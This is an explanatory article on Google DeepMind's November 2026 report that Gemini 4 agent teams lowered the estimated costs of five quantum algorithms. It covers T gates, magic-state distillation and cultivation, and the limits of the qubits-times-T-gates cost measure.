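# How Google DeepMind measured the cost of the quantum algorithms found by Gemini 4 agents

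## The November 2026 results and the terms needed to read them

A quantum computer stores information in the states of quantum systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. It should be able to solve some problems in chemistry, materials science and number theory that ordinary computers can't. Many of the algorithms already exist, but no machine is large and reliable enough to run them, so researchers compare the algorithms by counting how much quantum memory and how many resource-intensive operations each would need. In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Google Quantum AI, which builds the company's quantum processors, reported that teams of AI agents had lowered these counts for five known problems, in one case by a factor of 290. No quantum computer has run the new programs.

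### The release and the agents

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, a 25-author preprint submitted on 9 November. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the results on DeepMind's blog on 23 November, in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Google also put the supporting files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They include a library for reasoning about quantum programs in Lean, the exact problem statements, and the finished solutions. Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Anyone who downloads the files can use it to check the proofs again.

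An agent here is a language model that works through a long task by itself, with access to software tools. Faisal (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 4 Carbon in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*. Each researcher set up a separate team, which could be anything from a single agent to a hierarchy with specialists for design, error analysis and proof writing. The researchers put their expertise into the problem statements and did not steer the search after it began. Teams shared a wiki of proved solutions, reusable fragments and notes on dead ends, and every four hours their agents met on a forum to criticise one another's proposals. Shirobokov and colleagues traced the sources of the ideas behind the cost reductions in the three scientific simulations. Once the wiki and forum were both running, on average 61% of the reduction came from ideas within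 a team, 24% from the forum discussions and 15% from other teams' wiki entries.

### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, a qubit, can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex, and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The qubit is then in the state that was measured, and the original amplitudes are lost.

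Two qubits have four amplitudes (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), three have eight, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. The smallest circuit in DeepMind's results has 100 qubits, and so about 10³⁰ amplitudes, which an ordinary computer generally cannot track one by one. Measuring 100 qubits returns only one string of 100 bits, so a quantum computer does not deliver 10³⁰ answers at once. The designer of an algorithm therefore has to arrange the operations so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

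Gates are the basic operations on one or a few qubits. The X gate swaps a and b. The CNOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1. The T gate, which matters most for the cost figures, multiplies b by the complex number e^(iπ/4) and leaves a alone. This doesn't change the odds if someone measures the qubit right away, but it changes how the amplitudes add or cancel after later gates. A circuit is an ordered list of gates and the qubits each one acts on.

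*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why designing a good circuit is harder than writing ordinary code. First, an ordinary program can inspect an intermediate value and skip the steps it does not need. In a quantum circuit that value may be in superposition, and inspecting it would destroy the superposition. The circuit therefore has to include the gates for every case, and all of them add to its cost, even those that matter only for a few inputs. Second, the computation has to be reversible. A designer cannot just overwrite a scratch result, because what remains of it would stay entangled with the answer (the two would no longer have separate states) and the amplitudes would stop cancelling as intended. The circuit needs further steps to clear the scratch work, which occupies qubits until then.

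Those workspace qubits are called ancillas. Each one starts at 0 and must end at 0. They can take up much of the machine. The earlier published circuit for the fusion problem needs 5,650 qubits, of which 3,948 hold the simulated particles and 1,702 are ancillas. The agents' circuit also uses 3,948 qubits for the particles but only 390 ancillas, for a total of 4,338.

Measurement also makes debugging harder. A programmer who suspects an error in ordinary software can stop the program halfway and look at its variables. *QEDIA* (2026), a paper on proving quantum programs correct in Lean, explains that this is difficult on a quantum computer because measuring a state generally changes it, and a theorem of quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state to examine later. This is part of why the DeepMind team relied on proofs.

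### Logical qubits and resource estimates

Real qubits, unlike the ideal ones described so far, are noisy. Stray heat and fields and imperfect control pulses disturb their amplitudes, and over a long computation the errors accumulate until the output is useless. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), today's machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, which is too few for many useful algorithms even before allowing for noise.

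The standard remedy for noise is error correction. Engineers spread the information of one qubit over many hardware qubits and repeatedly check these for signs of error, so that they can correct errors as fast as noise causes them. The hardware qubits are called physical qubits, and the protected qubit they form together is called a logical qubit. A machine that can compute on logical qubits while correcting errors is fault-tolerant. Every qubit count in DeepMind's results refers to logical qubits, so the fusion circuit's 4,338 qubits are not comparable with the number a manufacturer advertises for a chip, which is a count of physical qubits.

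No available machine can run these algorithms, so their cost has to come from a resource estimate, a count made from a description of the circuit. Large circuits consist mostly of repetition, so nobody needs to write out every gate. The agents' fusion circuit repeats one block, called a walk step, about 747,000 times in an average run, and each repetition takes roughly 141,500 T gates, for a total of about 1.057 × 10¹¹ T gates. When a circuit measures some qubits midway and the outcome decides which gates come next, Shirobokov and colleagues use the outcome with the highest cost.

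Google DeepMind then combines memory and gates into one number, the spacetime cost, which is a circuit's peak number of logical qubits multiplied by its total number of T gates. Only T gates are counted because error correction makes them require far more resources than most other gates. For the fusion circuit, 4,338 logical qubits times 1.057 × 10¹¹ T gates gives 4.59 × 10¹⁴. This number has no everyday unit. It is useful for comparing two circuits that do the same job, but of little use for judging either one alone.

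Gu and colleagues scored circuits in the same way in a project that Anthropic announced in October 2026, a month before DeepMind's release. The language model Claude designed circuits for eight tasks, and an automated evaluator scored them on how many qubits and Toffoli gates (three-qubit gates that also take many resources to run) they used. For seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed substantially fewer of both than the best published ones.

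### The five results

Each figure in DeepMind's results is a comparison with a baseline, the cost of an earlier published method. The team sometimes updated this baseline or calculated it from the published details. Four of the five results use spacetime cost.

| Problem | What it is for | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction | Logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | Turning numbers held in qubits into rotation angles, a routine inside many larger algorithms | at least 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290× | 245 → 100 |
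| Fusion stopping power | Predicting how fast an alpha particle loses energy in the hydrogen fuel of laser-driven fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× | 5,650 → 4,338 |
| Photochemistry | Following the electrons and nuclei of a light-sensitive molecule as they move together | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× | 6,198 → 6,033 |
| Cytochrome P450 | Finding the energy levels of a short-lived form of the enzymes that break down most medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× | 481 → 333 |
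| Parallel search | Finding marked items in an unsorted list with several queries at a time | in oracle rounds | in oracle rounds | up to 2.57× | not part of the measure |

The costs span ten orders of magnitude because the problems differ in kind. The arcsin circuit is a component that programmers would call from a larger algorithm, perhaps many times. It takes a number y between −1 and 1, stored in 25 qubits, and adds an approximation of arcsin(y) to a second register of 25 qubits. The fusion and photochemistry circuits simulate hundreds of particles over a stretch of time, and each needs about 10¹¹ T gates even after the reductions. The fusion figure is the average for one run, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. The largest reduction in the table, 290-fold, is for arcsin, by far the smallest circuit, and it does not lower the cost of any of the three simulations by that factor.

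The last row is on a different scale from the others. In a search problem, the oracle is the subroutine that recognises the items being searched for, called marked items. An oracle round is one use of it, possibly on several items in parallel. Shirobokov and colleagues count only the expected number of rounds and do not count other resources, including qubits and T gates. The 2.57 is also a best case, from the version of the task that requires finding all the marked items. The gain varies with the number of items and the number of queries run at once.

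The word "speedup" has caused some confusion about the largest figure. The blog post calls the arcsin result "a 290x speedup", a phrase quoted in English in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news item. The 290 is a ratio of what the same post, when discussing fusion, calls "computing cost", defined as "a metric that combines required qubits and operations". The arcsin baseline takes 245 qubits and 440,576 T gates, and the new circuit takes 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates. That is 2.45 times fewer qubits and about 119 times fewer T gates, and multiplying the two reductions gives a little over 290.

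In the model behind the measure, running time follows the number of T gates and memory follows the number of qubits. On that reading, only the factor of 119 concerns speed, and it comes from counting gates, not from timing a program. The saving in qubits may well prove more useful on an early machine, but it does not make the program finish sooner. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, repeated the blog's wording in its headline as a 290-fold gain in speed, although its summary adds Google's caution that the results show only that fewer resources are needed. Faisal's word, "cheaper", is closer to what the team counted.

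## Why T gates are counted and most other gates are not, 2005–2024

Long before the agents' work, researchers began counting T gates and leaving out CNOTs and most other gates. They did this because a quantum computer can apply some gates almost directly to error-corrected qubits, but each T gate uses up a specially prepared qubit. For years, preparing that qubit took roughly a hundred times the resources of a CNOT.

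### Clifford gates

The free gates are the Clifford gates. Three of them are enough to build all the others:

- H, the Hadamard gate, turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into ((a + b)|0⟩ + (a − b)|1⟩)/√2. It takes a qubit from 0 to an equal superposition, and a second H takes it back.
- S multiplies b by i and leaves a alone. Two T gates in a row make one S.
- CNOT is the two-qubit gate from the previous section.

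The X gate is also a Clifford gate, and so is Z, which changes the sign of b. X, Z and their combination Y are the Pauli gates.

By the Gottesman–Knill theorem, an ordinary computer can efficiently predict the output of a circuit of Clifford gates, even when the circuit puts thousands of qubits into superposition and entangles them. Bravyi and Kitaev explain this using the Pauli gates in *Universal quantum computation with ideal Clifford gates and noisy ancillas* (2005). The state |0⟩ is the only one-qubit state that Z leaves unchanged, and the equal superposition |0⟩ + |1⟩ is the only one that X leaves unchanged. A program can therefore describe a state by listing the Pauli gates that leave it unchanged instead of its amplitudes. For n qubits, the list has n strings of n letters, and each string has a sign. A Clifford gate turns each string into a single other string, so the program only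 has to update the list. For 100 qubits, that means storing 100 strings of 100 letters instead of about 10³⁰ amplitudes.

A T gate turns X into (X + Y)/√2, which is a sum of two strings. Each further T gate can double the number of terms, so the shortcut soon becomes useless. A circuit worth running on a quantum computer therefore needs T gates or some other non-Clifford gate. *Quantum circuit optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Clifford and T gates together can approximate any quantum computation as closely as one likes. T gates are resource-intensive because of error correction.

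### Why no code makes every gate cheap

The simplest way to apply a gate to a logical qubit is to apply a small gate to each of its physical qubits separately. For a gate on two logical qubits, each physical qubit of the first interacts only with its counterpart in the second. Gates applied this way are called transversal. If one of the small gates goes wrong, it damages at most one physical qubit in each logical qubit, which the code can correct. If the physical qubits of one logical qubit interacted with each other, a single fault could spread to all of them.

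Computing with transversal gates alone would be ideal, but Eastin and Knill (2008), in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets*, proved that this is impossible for any code that can detect an arbitrary error on a single physical qubit. Suppose such a code had a transversal rotation for every angle. A rotation by a very small angle would change each physical qubit separately and only slightly. The code detects changes to single physical qubits as errors, so these tiny changes cannot alter the logical information unnoticed. The transversal gates that do alter it must therefore be separated by finite jumps, and there can be only finitely many of them. A finite set of operations cannot approximate every gate to arbitrary accuracy.

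The theorem does not single out the T gate. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), a textbook, mentions a seven-qubit code without a transversal T gate and notes that other codes have one. Those codes lack a transversal version of some other gate. DeepMind's measure assumes the surface code, which lays out physical qubits on a flat grid and needs interactions only between neighbours. Gidney (2017) states in *Halving the cost of quantum addition* that non-Clifford gates, such as T, have no low-overhead mechanism in this code.

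Eastin and Knill also describe the usual way around their theorem, which covers only gates that involve no measurement. A machine can instead prepare ancillas, test them by measuring, discard the bad ones and connect only the good ones to the data.

### How a magic state becomes a T gate

The ancilla for a T gate is a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2, called a magic state or T state. It is what a T gate would produce from an equal superposition, so it holds the effect of the gate in advance. Gidney describes the standard way to transfer that effect to a data qubit a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. With ω for e^(iπ/4), and leaving out the common factor 1/√2, it works as follows:

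1. The data qubit and the magic state together have four amplitudes. For 00, 01, 10 and 11 (data qubit first) they are a, ωa, b and ωb.
2. A CNOT flips the magic qubit if the data qubit is 1. This exchanges the last two amplitudes, which gives a, ωa, ωb and b.
3. The machine measures the magic qubit and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the data qubit is in the state a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩, and the T gate is complete.
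4. After a 1, the data qubit is in the state ωa|0⟩ + b|1⟩. An S gate multiplies b by i, which equals ω², and the result is ω(a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩). The common factor ω has no observable effect, so the T gate is complete in this case as well.

Applying a T gate with a magic state requires only Clifford gates and a measurement, but the measurement destroys the magic state, so every T gate needs a new one. The agents' fusion circuit would use about 10¹¹ magic states in one run.

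### Distillation

A machine can easily make a poor magic state by applying an ordinary T gate to one physical qubit and then encoding the result in a logical qubit, along with any error from the gate. When the magic state is used, the error passes to the data. Bravyi and Kitaev showed how to turn several poor magic states into one good one, a process they named magic state distillation. It uses only Clifford gates and measurements, which they assumed were perfect. For the state used here, it works if the input states' error probability is below about 14%.

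Their method relies on a 15-qubit code that does have a transversal T gate. In the form most often taught, the machine first prepares an equal superposition encoded in this code. It then applies a T gate to each of the 15 qubits, using 15 poor magic states. Because the gate is transversal, this also applies a T gate to the encoded qubit, up to a Clifford correction. The machine then measures the code's error checks. If any check fails, it discards everything and starts again. Otherwise, it decodes the 15 qubits into a single magic state.

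One or two faulty inputs always set off a check, but three faulty inputs go undetected in 35 of the 455 possible combinations of three inputs out of 15. If each input is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the error of the output is about 35p³. For p = 0.001, this is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 29,000 times lower than the error of the inputs. Each attempt uses up 15 states, and the machine discards about 1.5% of its attempts.

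This error rate is still too high for the fusion circuit, because at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per gate, about 3,700 of its 1.057 × 10¹¹ T gates would fail. A second round uses 15 outputs of the first, and therefore 225 of the original states. It lowers the error to about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, provided that the Clifford gates add no errors of their own.

Distillation takes many qubits and much time because its inputs are logical qubits and every step is a logical operation. Gidney, Shutty and Jones call this its main inefficiency in *Magic state cultivation* (2024). Jones, in *Novel constructions for the fault-tolerant Toffoli gate* (2012), put a T gate at about 100 times the circuit volume of a CNOT or H gate, where volume means qubits multiplied by time steps. *Logic Synthesis for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2013) reports that a single T gate with its distillation takes up more volume than all the rest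 of a Toffoli circuit. Ruiz and colleagues still put the ratio at about two orders of magnitude in 2025. At that ratio, leaving out Clifford gates such as CNOT and H changes the total volume little unless a circuit has very many of them for each T gate. Gidney expected error-corrected machines to spend much of their time waiting for magic states, so that the number of T gates would largely determine the running time.

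### The Toffoli gate, from seven T gates to four

Most of the T gates in arithmetic circuits come from Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits x, y and z, and flips z if x and y are both 1. If z starts at 0, it ends as the logical AND of x and y. Ordinary computers add, multiply and compare numbers using ANDs and a few simpler operations. Quantum circuits do the same, using Toffoli gates for the ANDs and mostly Clifford gates for the simpler operations. Of the 3,698 T gates in the agents' arcsin circuit, 3,104 are used for ANDs.

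The textbook construction of a Toffoli gate uses seven T gates. Jones reduced this to four by adapting a circuit by Peter Selinger, which uses four T gates and flips the target correctly but also multiplies the amplitude by −i whenever x and y are both 1. Jones applied this circuit to a fresh ancilla instead of the real target. The ancilla then becomes 1 exactly when the unwanted factor appears, so an S gate on the ancilla cancels the factor by multiplying the amplitude by i. A CNOT passes the result to the real target, and a measurement removes the ancilla.

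Gidney saw that it is often better to keep the ancilla for a while. An arithmetic circuit typically computes an AND, uses it in later steps and then has to clear it. Clearing it used to require a second Toffoli gate, so computing and clearing the AND took eight T gates in total. Gidney's "temporary logical-AND" uses four T gates to compute the value and none to erase it.

*Measurement-based uncomputation of quantum circuits for modular arithmetic* (2024) describes the erasure as an H gate, a measurement and, depending on the outcome, a CZ gate. CZ is a Clifford gate that changes the sign of the amplitude if two qubits are both 1. Measuring the ancilla directly would reveal whether x and y are both 1 and destroy the superposition. After the H gate, the measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever x and y are, so it reveals nothing about them. If the outcome is 0, the ancilla is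 clear and the data are unchanged. If it is 1, the part of the superposition in which x and y are both 1 has the wrong sign, and a CZ on x and y corrects it. Computing the AND still takes T gates, because a measurement cannot be run in reverse.

This halved the number of T gates needed to add two n-bit numbers, from about 8n to about 4n. A five-bit adder needs four ANDs and thus 16 T gates. Gidney lowered an earlier estimate for factoring a 2048-bit number from 2 × 10¹² magic states, which assumed seven T gates per Toffoli, to 8 × 10¹¹. Four T gates is the proven minimum for a single Toffoli gate, but the proof does not rule out a lower average in circuits with many Toffolis.

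*Sum-of-squares compilation of matrix-model dynamics for NISQ and fault-tolerant hardware* (2026), which counts T gates the same way, warns that although a single AND can be erased without T gates, a whole subroutine can't automatically be undone without them. Running an n-bit adder backwards means computing and erasing the same n − 1 ANDs again, so undoing an addition this way takes another 4(n − 1) T gates.

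### Converting Toffoli counts, and the cost of rotations

Many papers report Toffoli gates instead of T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues convert these counts by allowing four T gates per Toffoli gate, which also covers erasing its result. For example, the earlier fusion method needs 2.40 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates in an average run, which they list as 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates (not 9.60 × 10¹¹, because the Toffoli count is rounded).

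Other estimates count a different number of T gates per Toffoli gate. Older ones count seven. Ruiz and colleagues, whose AlphaTensor-Quantum system searches for circuits with few T gates, count only two, because some factories first make a magic state for a whole Toffoli gate and can then convert it into two T states.

If two circuits consist entirely of Toffoli gates, the number of T gates counted per Toffoli cancels out of the comparison. Otherwise, this rate can change which circuit has the lower total, as it does in the arcsin problem. One of the agents' intermediate circuits uses 1,038 Toffoli gates, and their final circuit uses 776 plus 594 separate T gates. Both use 100 qubits. At four T gates per Toffoli, the totals are 4,152 and 3,698, so the final circuit's is 11% lower. At two, they are 2,076 and 2,146, so the final circuit's is 3% higher. The overall reduction from the published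 baseline would still be about 250-fold, so it hardly depends on the rate.

Rotations also require T gates. The T, S and Z gates change the phase of b by 45, 90 and 180 degrees, but algorithms use many other angles, such as those calculated from the structure of a molecule. A machine with only Clifford and T gates has to approximate such a rotation with a sequence of those gates. The number of T gates in the sequence grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so each additional decimal digit adds roughly the same number. In the agents' photochemistry circuit, 76 of the roughly 30,200 T gates in each walk step are used for these rotations.

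A circuit can also perform a rotation by adding a number to a register held in a superposition called a phase gradient state. Adding k to this register only multiplies the amplitude by a phase proportional to k. With Gidney's adder, the addition takes about 4n T gates for an n-bit number, plus the T gates needed to prepare the register once. The agents' fusion circuit sets aside 48 qubits for such a register.

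### Cultivation and the case against counting only T gates

In 2024 a cheaper source of magic states appeared. Gidney and colleagues gave a method they call magic state cultivation, which gradually improves a single state where distillation combines many. It has three stages:

1. Injection. The machine creates a magic state in a small colour code, a code whose Clifford gates are all transversal.
2. Cultivation. One particular Clifford gate leaves the magic state unchanged and flips the sign of the opposite, faulty state. By measuring the effect of this gate, the machine can tell the two apart. It needs only physical gates for this, not logical ones. After passing the test, the state moves to a slightly larger code for another test. If any check fails, the machine starts over.
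3. Escape. The state is now more reliable than the small code can keep it, so the machine quickly enlarges the code to a full surface-code patch.

Most attempts fail, but usually early, when few qubits are involved. With a physical error rate of 0.001, simulated magic states had an error of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 99% of attempts were discarded. At half that physical error rate, the error fell to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the discards to 90%. Gidney and colleagues estimate that cultivating a state takes about as many physical gates as one CNOT between logical qubits of similar reliability, and they expect a complete T gate to need about twice the resources of that CNOT.

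If a T gate takes the same resources as two CNOTs, rather than a hundred, then counting T gates and ignoring CNOTs could rank circuits wrongly. Gidney and colleagues give adders as an example. Designers have favoured ripple-carry adders, which pass the carry from one bit to the next, because they use few T gates. Carry-lookahead adders need more T gates but can finish sooner, because they work out the carries in parallel. They could be the better choice if magic states took few resources to make.

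Saving T gates by using more ancillas also becomes less worthwhile. In 2017, Gidney estimated that occupying an ancilla for one measurement step took the same resources as producing 1/480 of a magic state. On that estimate, the new adder needed fewer resources than the older one for numbers of up to 1,920 bits, and Gidney noted that this limit would fall as magic states took fewer resources to produce. Among DeepMind's results, the objection seems to apply most to cytochrome P450. For that problem, the agents replaced table lookups, which need T gates, with operations that mostly use CNOTs, which the cost measure does not count.

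One of the two main replies is that cultivated states are not reliable enough for the largest circuits. The table below shows the expected number of faulty T gates per run for three of the agents' circuits, calculated by multiplying the number of T gates in each circuit by the error rate of each kind of magic state.

| Source of the magic states | Error per state | Arcsin | Cytochrome P450 | Fusion |
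|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of distillation, inputs with error 0.001 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 46 | 3,700 |
| Cultivation, physical error rate 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000007 | 2.6 | 210 |
| Cultivation, physical error rate 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Two rounds of distillation, inputs with error 0.001 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | negligible | negligible | negligible |

On the better hardware, cultivation alone would probably be enough for the P450 circuit, but the fusion circuit would still need a further round of purification. Gidney and colleagues describe a factory that does this by turning eight cultivated states into one state for a Toffoli gate. Jones found in 2012 that a circuit of this type reduces an error rate of p to about 28p², which would turn 2 × 10⁻⁹ into roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Each Toffoli gate then requires eight cultivated states and the logical operations that combine them,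 so in the largest circuits it still takes far more resources than a CNOT.

The same circuit shows another weakness of the T count, which doesn't reflect differences in quality between T gates. In an example by Jones, a Toffoli gate made from four very reliable T gates used about 1,745 raw magic states. A version with eight less reliable T gates reached the same target error rate with about 698.

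The cultivation figures are also less certain than those for distillation. The full circuits were too large to simulate with T gates, so Gidney and colleagues substituted S gates and doubled the resulting error. They could check this doubling only for the smaller version of the method, and they did not simulate the step in which the data qubit uses up the state. Google has since run cultivation on a superconducting processor. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) finds that a single condition determines which faults escape detection in both cultivation and distillation.

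The other reply is that the machine doesn't have to carry out Clifford gates. A Clifford gate turns one Pauli measurement into another, so the control software can skip the gate and adjust the later measurements to match. Bravyi and Kitaev had already noted that all the Clifford gates can be postponed to the end of a computation in this way. Shirobokov and colleagues rely on this when they leave Clifford gates out of their count. On such a machine, a CNOT takes no time of its own, and the running time depends on the number of T gates even if magic states take few resources to prepare.

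This is a good answer for that kind of machine, but if magic states become easy to produce, that might be a reason to build another kind. The adjusted measurements can involve many distant qubits, which the machine has to connect. Gidney and colleagues point out that a widely cited design by Daniel Litinski has large overheads for these connections so that its magic state factories can run all the time. That makes sense when magic states are the scarce resource. If they aren't, a machine that performs its CNOTs directly might do better, and the number of T gates would be a less reliable guide to its running time.

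Later estimates have mostly adopted the less resource-intensive magic states but still count gates the old way. Gidney's 2025 paper *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* uses cultivation to reduce the space needed for distillation, but still reports the size of the computation in Toffoli gates. Shirobokov and colleagues allow for either distillation or cultivation and assign the same weight to a T gate in both cases. Their Lean library counts each type of gate separately, so anyone who doubts the convention could assign a weight to CNOTs and compare the circuits again.

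## Multiplying qubits by T gates, and what the product leaves out

Google DeepMind's spacetime cost, the product of logical qubits and T gates, is roughly proportional to the resources a run uses on a flat surface-code machine that performs T gates one at a time. It is a less accurate measure of resource use on some of the other kinds of machine that engineers may well build.

### How the product follows from the hardware

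In the surface code, each logical qubit is a square patch of physical qubits. Its side length is the code distance, d, which is also the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. Only neighbouring physical qubits can interact, which rules out a transversal gate between two patches. *Surface code quantum computing by lattice surgery* (Horsman, Fowler and colleagues, 2011) instead merges and splits patches. To merge two patches, the machine fills the gap between them with fresh physical qubits and runs its error checks across the whole area, as if it were a single patch. The checks along the seam reveal one joint property of the pair, such as whether the two logical qubits are equal, but not the value of either. Measuring the appropriate row of physical qubits splits a patch in two again. Horsman and colleagues built a CNOT from these merges and splits.

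Any single check can give a wrong result, so the machine repeats the checks about d times for each merge. These d rounds make up one logical time step. Litinski (2018), in *A Game of Surface Codes*, treats the machine as a board of tiles, each with room for one patch, and counts every computation in tiles and steps. The product of qubits and T gates follows from this picture:

1. Software postpones all the Clifford gates to the end of the circuit. Each T gate that a Clifford gate passes may turn into a similar operation on several qubits at once.
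2. The machine carries out each of these operations by merging a magic state with all the patches involved. This takes one step, however many patches there are. Software postpones any Clifford correction as well.
3. If the machine uses one magic state per step, the number of steps equals the number of T gates.
4. Every patch needs error correction during every step, even if it takes no part in the operation. The machine therefore has to maintain all its logical qubits for the whole run.

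Litinski's fastest layout needs 2n + √(8n) + 1 tiles for n logical qubits, because the merges need free space to reach every patch. That is about 8,860 tiles for the 4,338 qubits of the agents' fusion circuit. Tiles times steps is therefore a little over twice the product of qubits and T gates. Litinski and Nickerson (2022), in *Active volume*, apply the same rule to a method of factoring 2048-bit numbers. The method uses 6,200 logical qubits and 6.1 billion T gates, so it would take 6.1 billion steps on a machine with room for 12,400 logical qubits. The factor of two applies to any circuit on such a machine, so it cancels when Shirobokov and colleagues compare two circuits.

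The product also indicates how reliable the logical qubits must be, since it is roughly the number of chances for a failure, counting one per qubit per step. For the whole fusion run to fail at most 10% of the time, each qubit's failure probability per step could be at most 0.1 divided by 4.59 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For the baseline circuit, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A machine meets a stricter error limit by using larger patches, which have a greater code distance, d. Huggins, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model*, estimate the error per qubit per round as 0.03 × Λ^(−(d+1)/2), where Λ is the code's threshold, about 0.01, divided by the physical error rate. With a physical error rate of 0.001, Λ is 10, and increasing d by two reduces the error rate tenfold. The 11.8-fold reduction for fusion would therefore lower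 the necessary distance by only about two.

### Why neither factor is enough alone

Circuit designers can often exchange qubits for gates, and table lookups are a good example. A lookup reads a stored number at an address that may be in superposition. If the table has 1,024 entries of 16 bits each, the simplest method takes about 1,024 Toffoli gates. A circuit can also load k entries at a time into extra qubits and then swap the right one into place. That takes about 1,024/k + 16(k − 1) Toffoli gates and 16(k − 1) extra qubits. The following figures are for a circuit that otherwise needs 100 qubits:

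| Entries loaded at once | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Toffoli gates × qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100 | 102,400 |
| 2 | 528 | 116 | 61,248 |
| 4 | 304 | 148 | 44,992 |
| 8 | 240 | 212 | 50,880 |
| 16 | 304 | 340 | 103,360 |

Loading eight entries at once uses the fewest gates and loading one uses the fewest qubits, but the product of the two counts is lowest at four. Loading four takes 64 more Toffoli gates than loading eight but saves 64 qubits.

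Recomputation instead saves qubits by repeating gates. A circuit with few ancillas erases an intermediate result to make room and calculates it again later. Shirobokov and colleagues did something similar when they updated the cytochrome P450 baseline. The published circuit has 1,150 qubits and 9,535 Toffoli gates per walk step. Their version loads its rotation angles in three batches that share the same qubits, which takes five lookups. This and some smaller changes bring it to 481 qubits and 11,517 Toffoli gates per step. The product of qubits and gates is about half as large, but the published circuit is better by T gates alone.

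The product also determines how many T gates an extra qubit must save to be worth adding, and this number depends on the size of the problem. Adding one qubit to the agents' photochemistry circuit raises the product by one part in 6,033, so it is worth adding if it saves more than about five of the roughly 30,200 T gates in each walk step. In the P450 circuit, which has only 333 qubits, an extra qubit has to save about 83 T gates per step. The agents therefore had much less reason to save qubits in photochemistry than in P450.

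The measure uses the circuit's peak number of qubits, which can overstate the improvement for arcsin. A larger algorithm would call this circuit while holding many other qubits, and those need error correction too. With 1,000 other qubits, the baseline would occupy 1,245 qubits and the new circuit 1,100, so the reduction during the call would be about 135-fold instead of 290-fold. As the number of other qubits grows, the figure approaches 119, the reduction in T gates alone.

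### Running T gates in parallel

A machine with enough magic state factories can run several T gates at once if none of them has to wait for another. Litinski sorts the T gates into layers, so that all the gates in a layer can run at the same time, and calls the number of layers the T depth. With enough hardware, the running time depends on the T depth instead of the total number of T gates.

Litinski's example is a circuit with 100 logical qubits and 10⁸ T gates in 10⁶ layers, on hardware with a physical error rate of 0.0001 and rounds of one microsecond. With a single factory, the run takes 4 hours on 55,000 physical qubits. Ten more factories and a faster layout shorten it to 22 minutes on 120,000 qubits, at one T gate per step. Running whole layers at once, on up to 330 million qubits, cuts it to one second.

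The second machine uses about 44,000 qubit-hours and the third about 92,000. In this example, full parallelism gives a much faster answer but roughly doubles the total resources. The product of qubits and T gates is still a fair guide to the total, but it doesn't show how much a user could shorten the run by adding hardware. It also leaves out the factories, which take up about a third of the second machine.

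A circuit with fewer T gates can still have more layers of them, and so a greater T depth, if each gate must run after the one before. Shirobokov and colleagues accept that qubits times T depth might be the better measure for parallel machines. Their proofs cover the number of T gates but not the number of layers.

The number of walk steps gives some indication of T depth, because each step has to wait for the previous one. The agents' fusion circuit has 12.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, so its T depth is lower unless each step became at least 12.8 times deeper. That seems unlikely, since each step has only 1.42 times as many T gates as before, but it is possible if the old steps were highly parallel. In photochemistry the number of steps fell by a factor of about 2.7, so a smaller increase in depth per step would cancel the reduction. For P450 the number of steps fell by only 3%.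 Almost all of the saving in T gates there comes from using 40% fewer per step, and the remaining gates could form fewer layers, the same number or more.

### Machines on which idle qubits take fewer resources

Most logical qubits are idle at any given moment. Litinski and Nickerson give the example of a 2,000-qubit computation that runs Toffoli gates and other small operations one after another. Idle qubits can account for more than 99% of its product of qubits and T gates.

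They propose a machine that runs other operations on hardware normally taken up by waiting qubits. Half of its modules store qubits and the other half carry out operations, and connections between distant modules let many operations run at once. The cost is then the active volume, the total of the patches and steps that each operation itself takes up. For the factoring method, the active volume is 44 times lower than the product of qubits and T gates. The long connections are the main obstacle, because they suit computers that use photons as qubits, which can travel through optical fibre, better than Google's superconducting chips, where qubits connect only to their neighbours.

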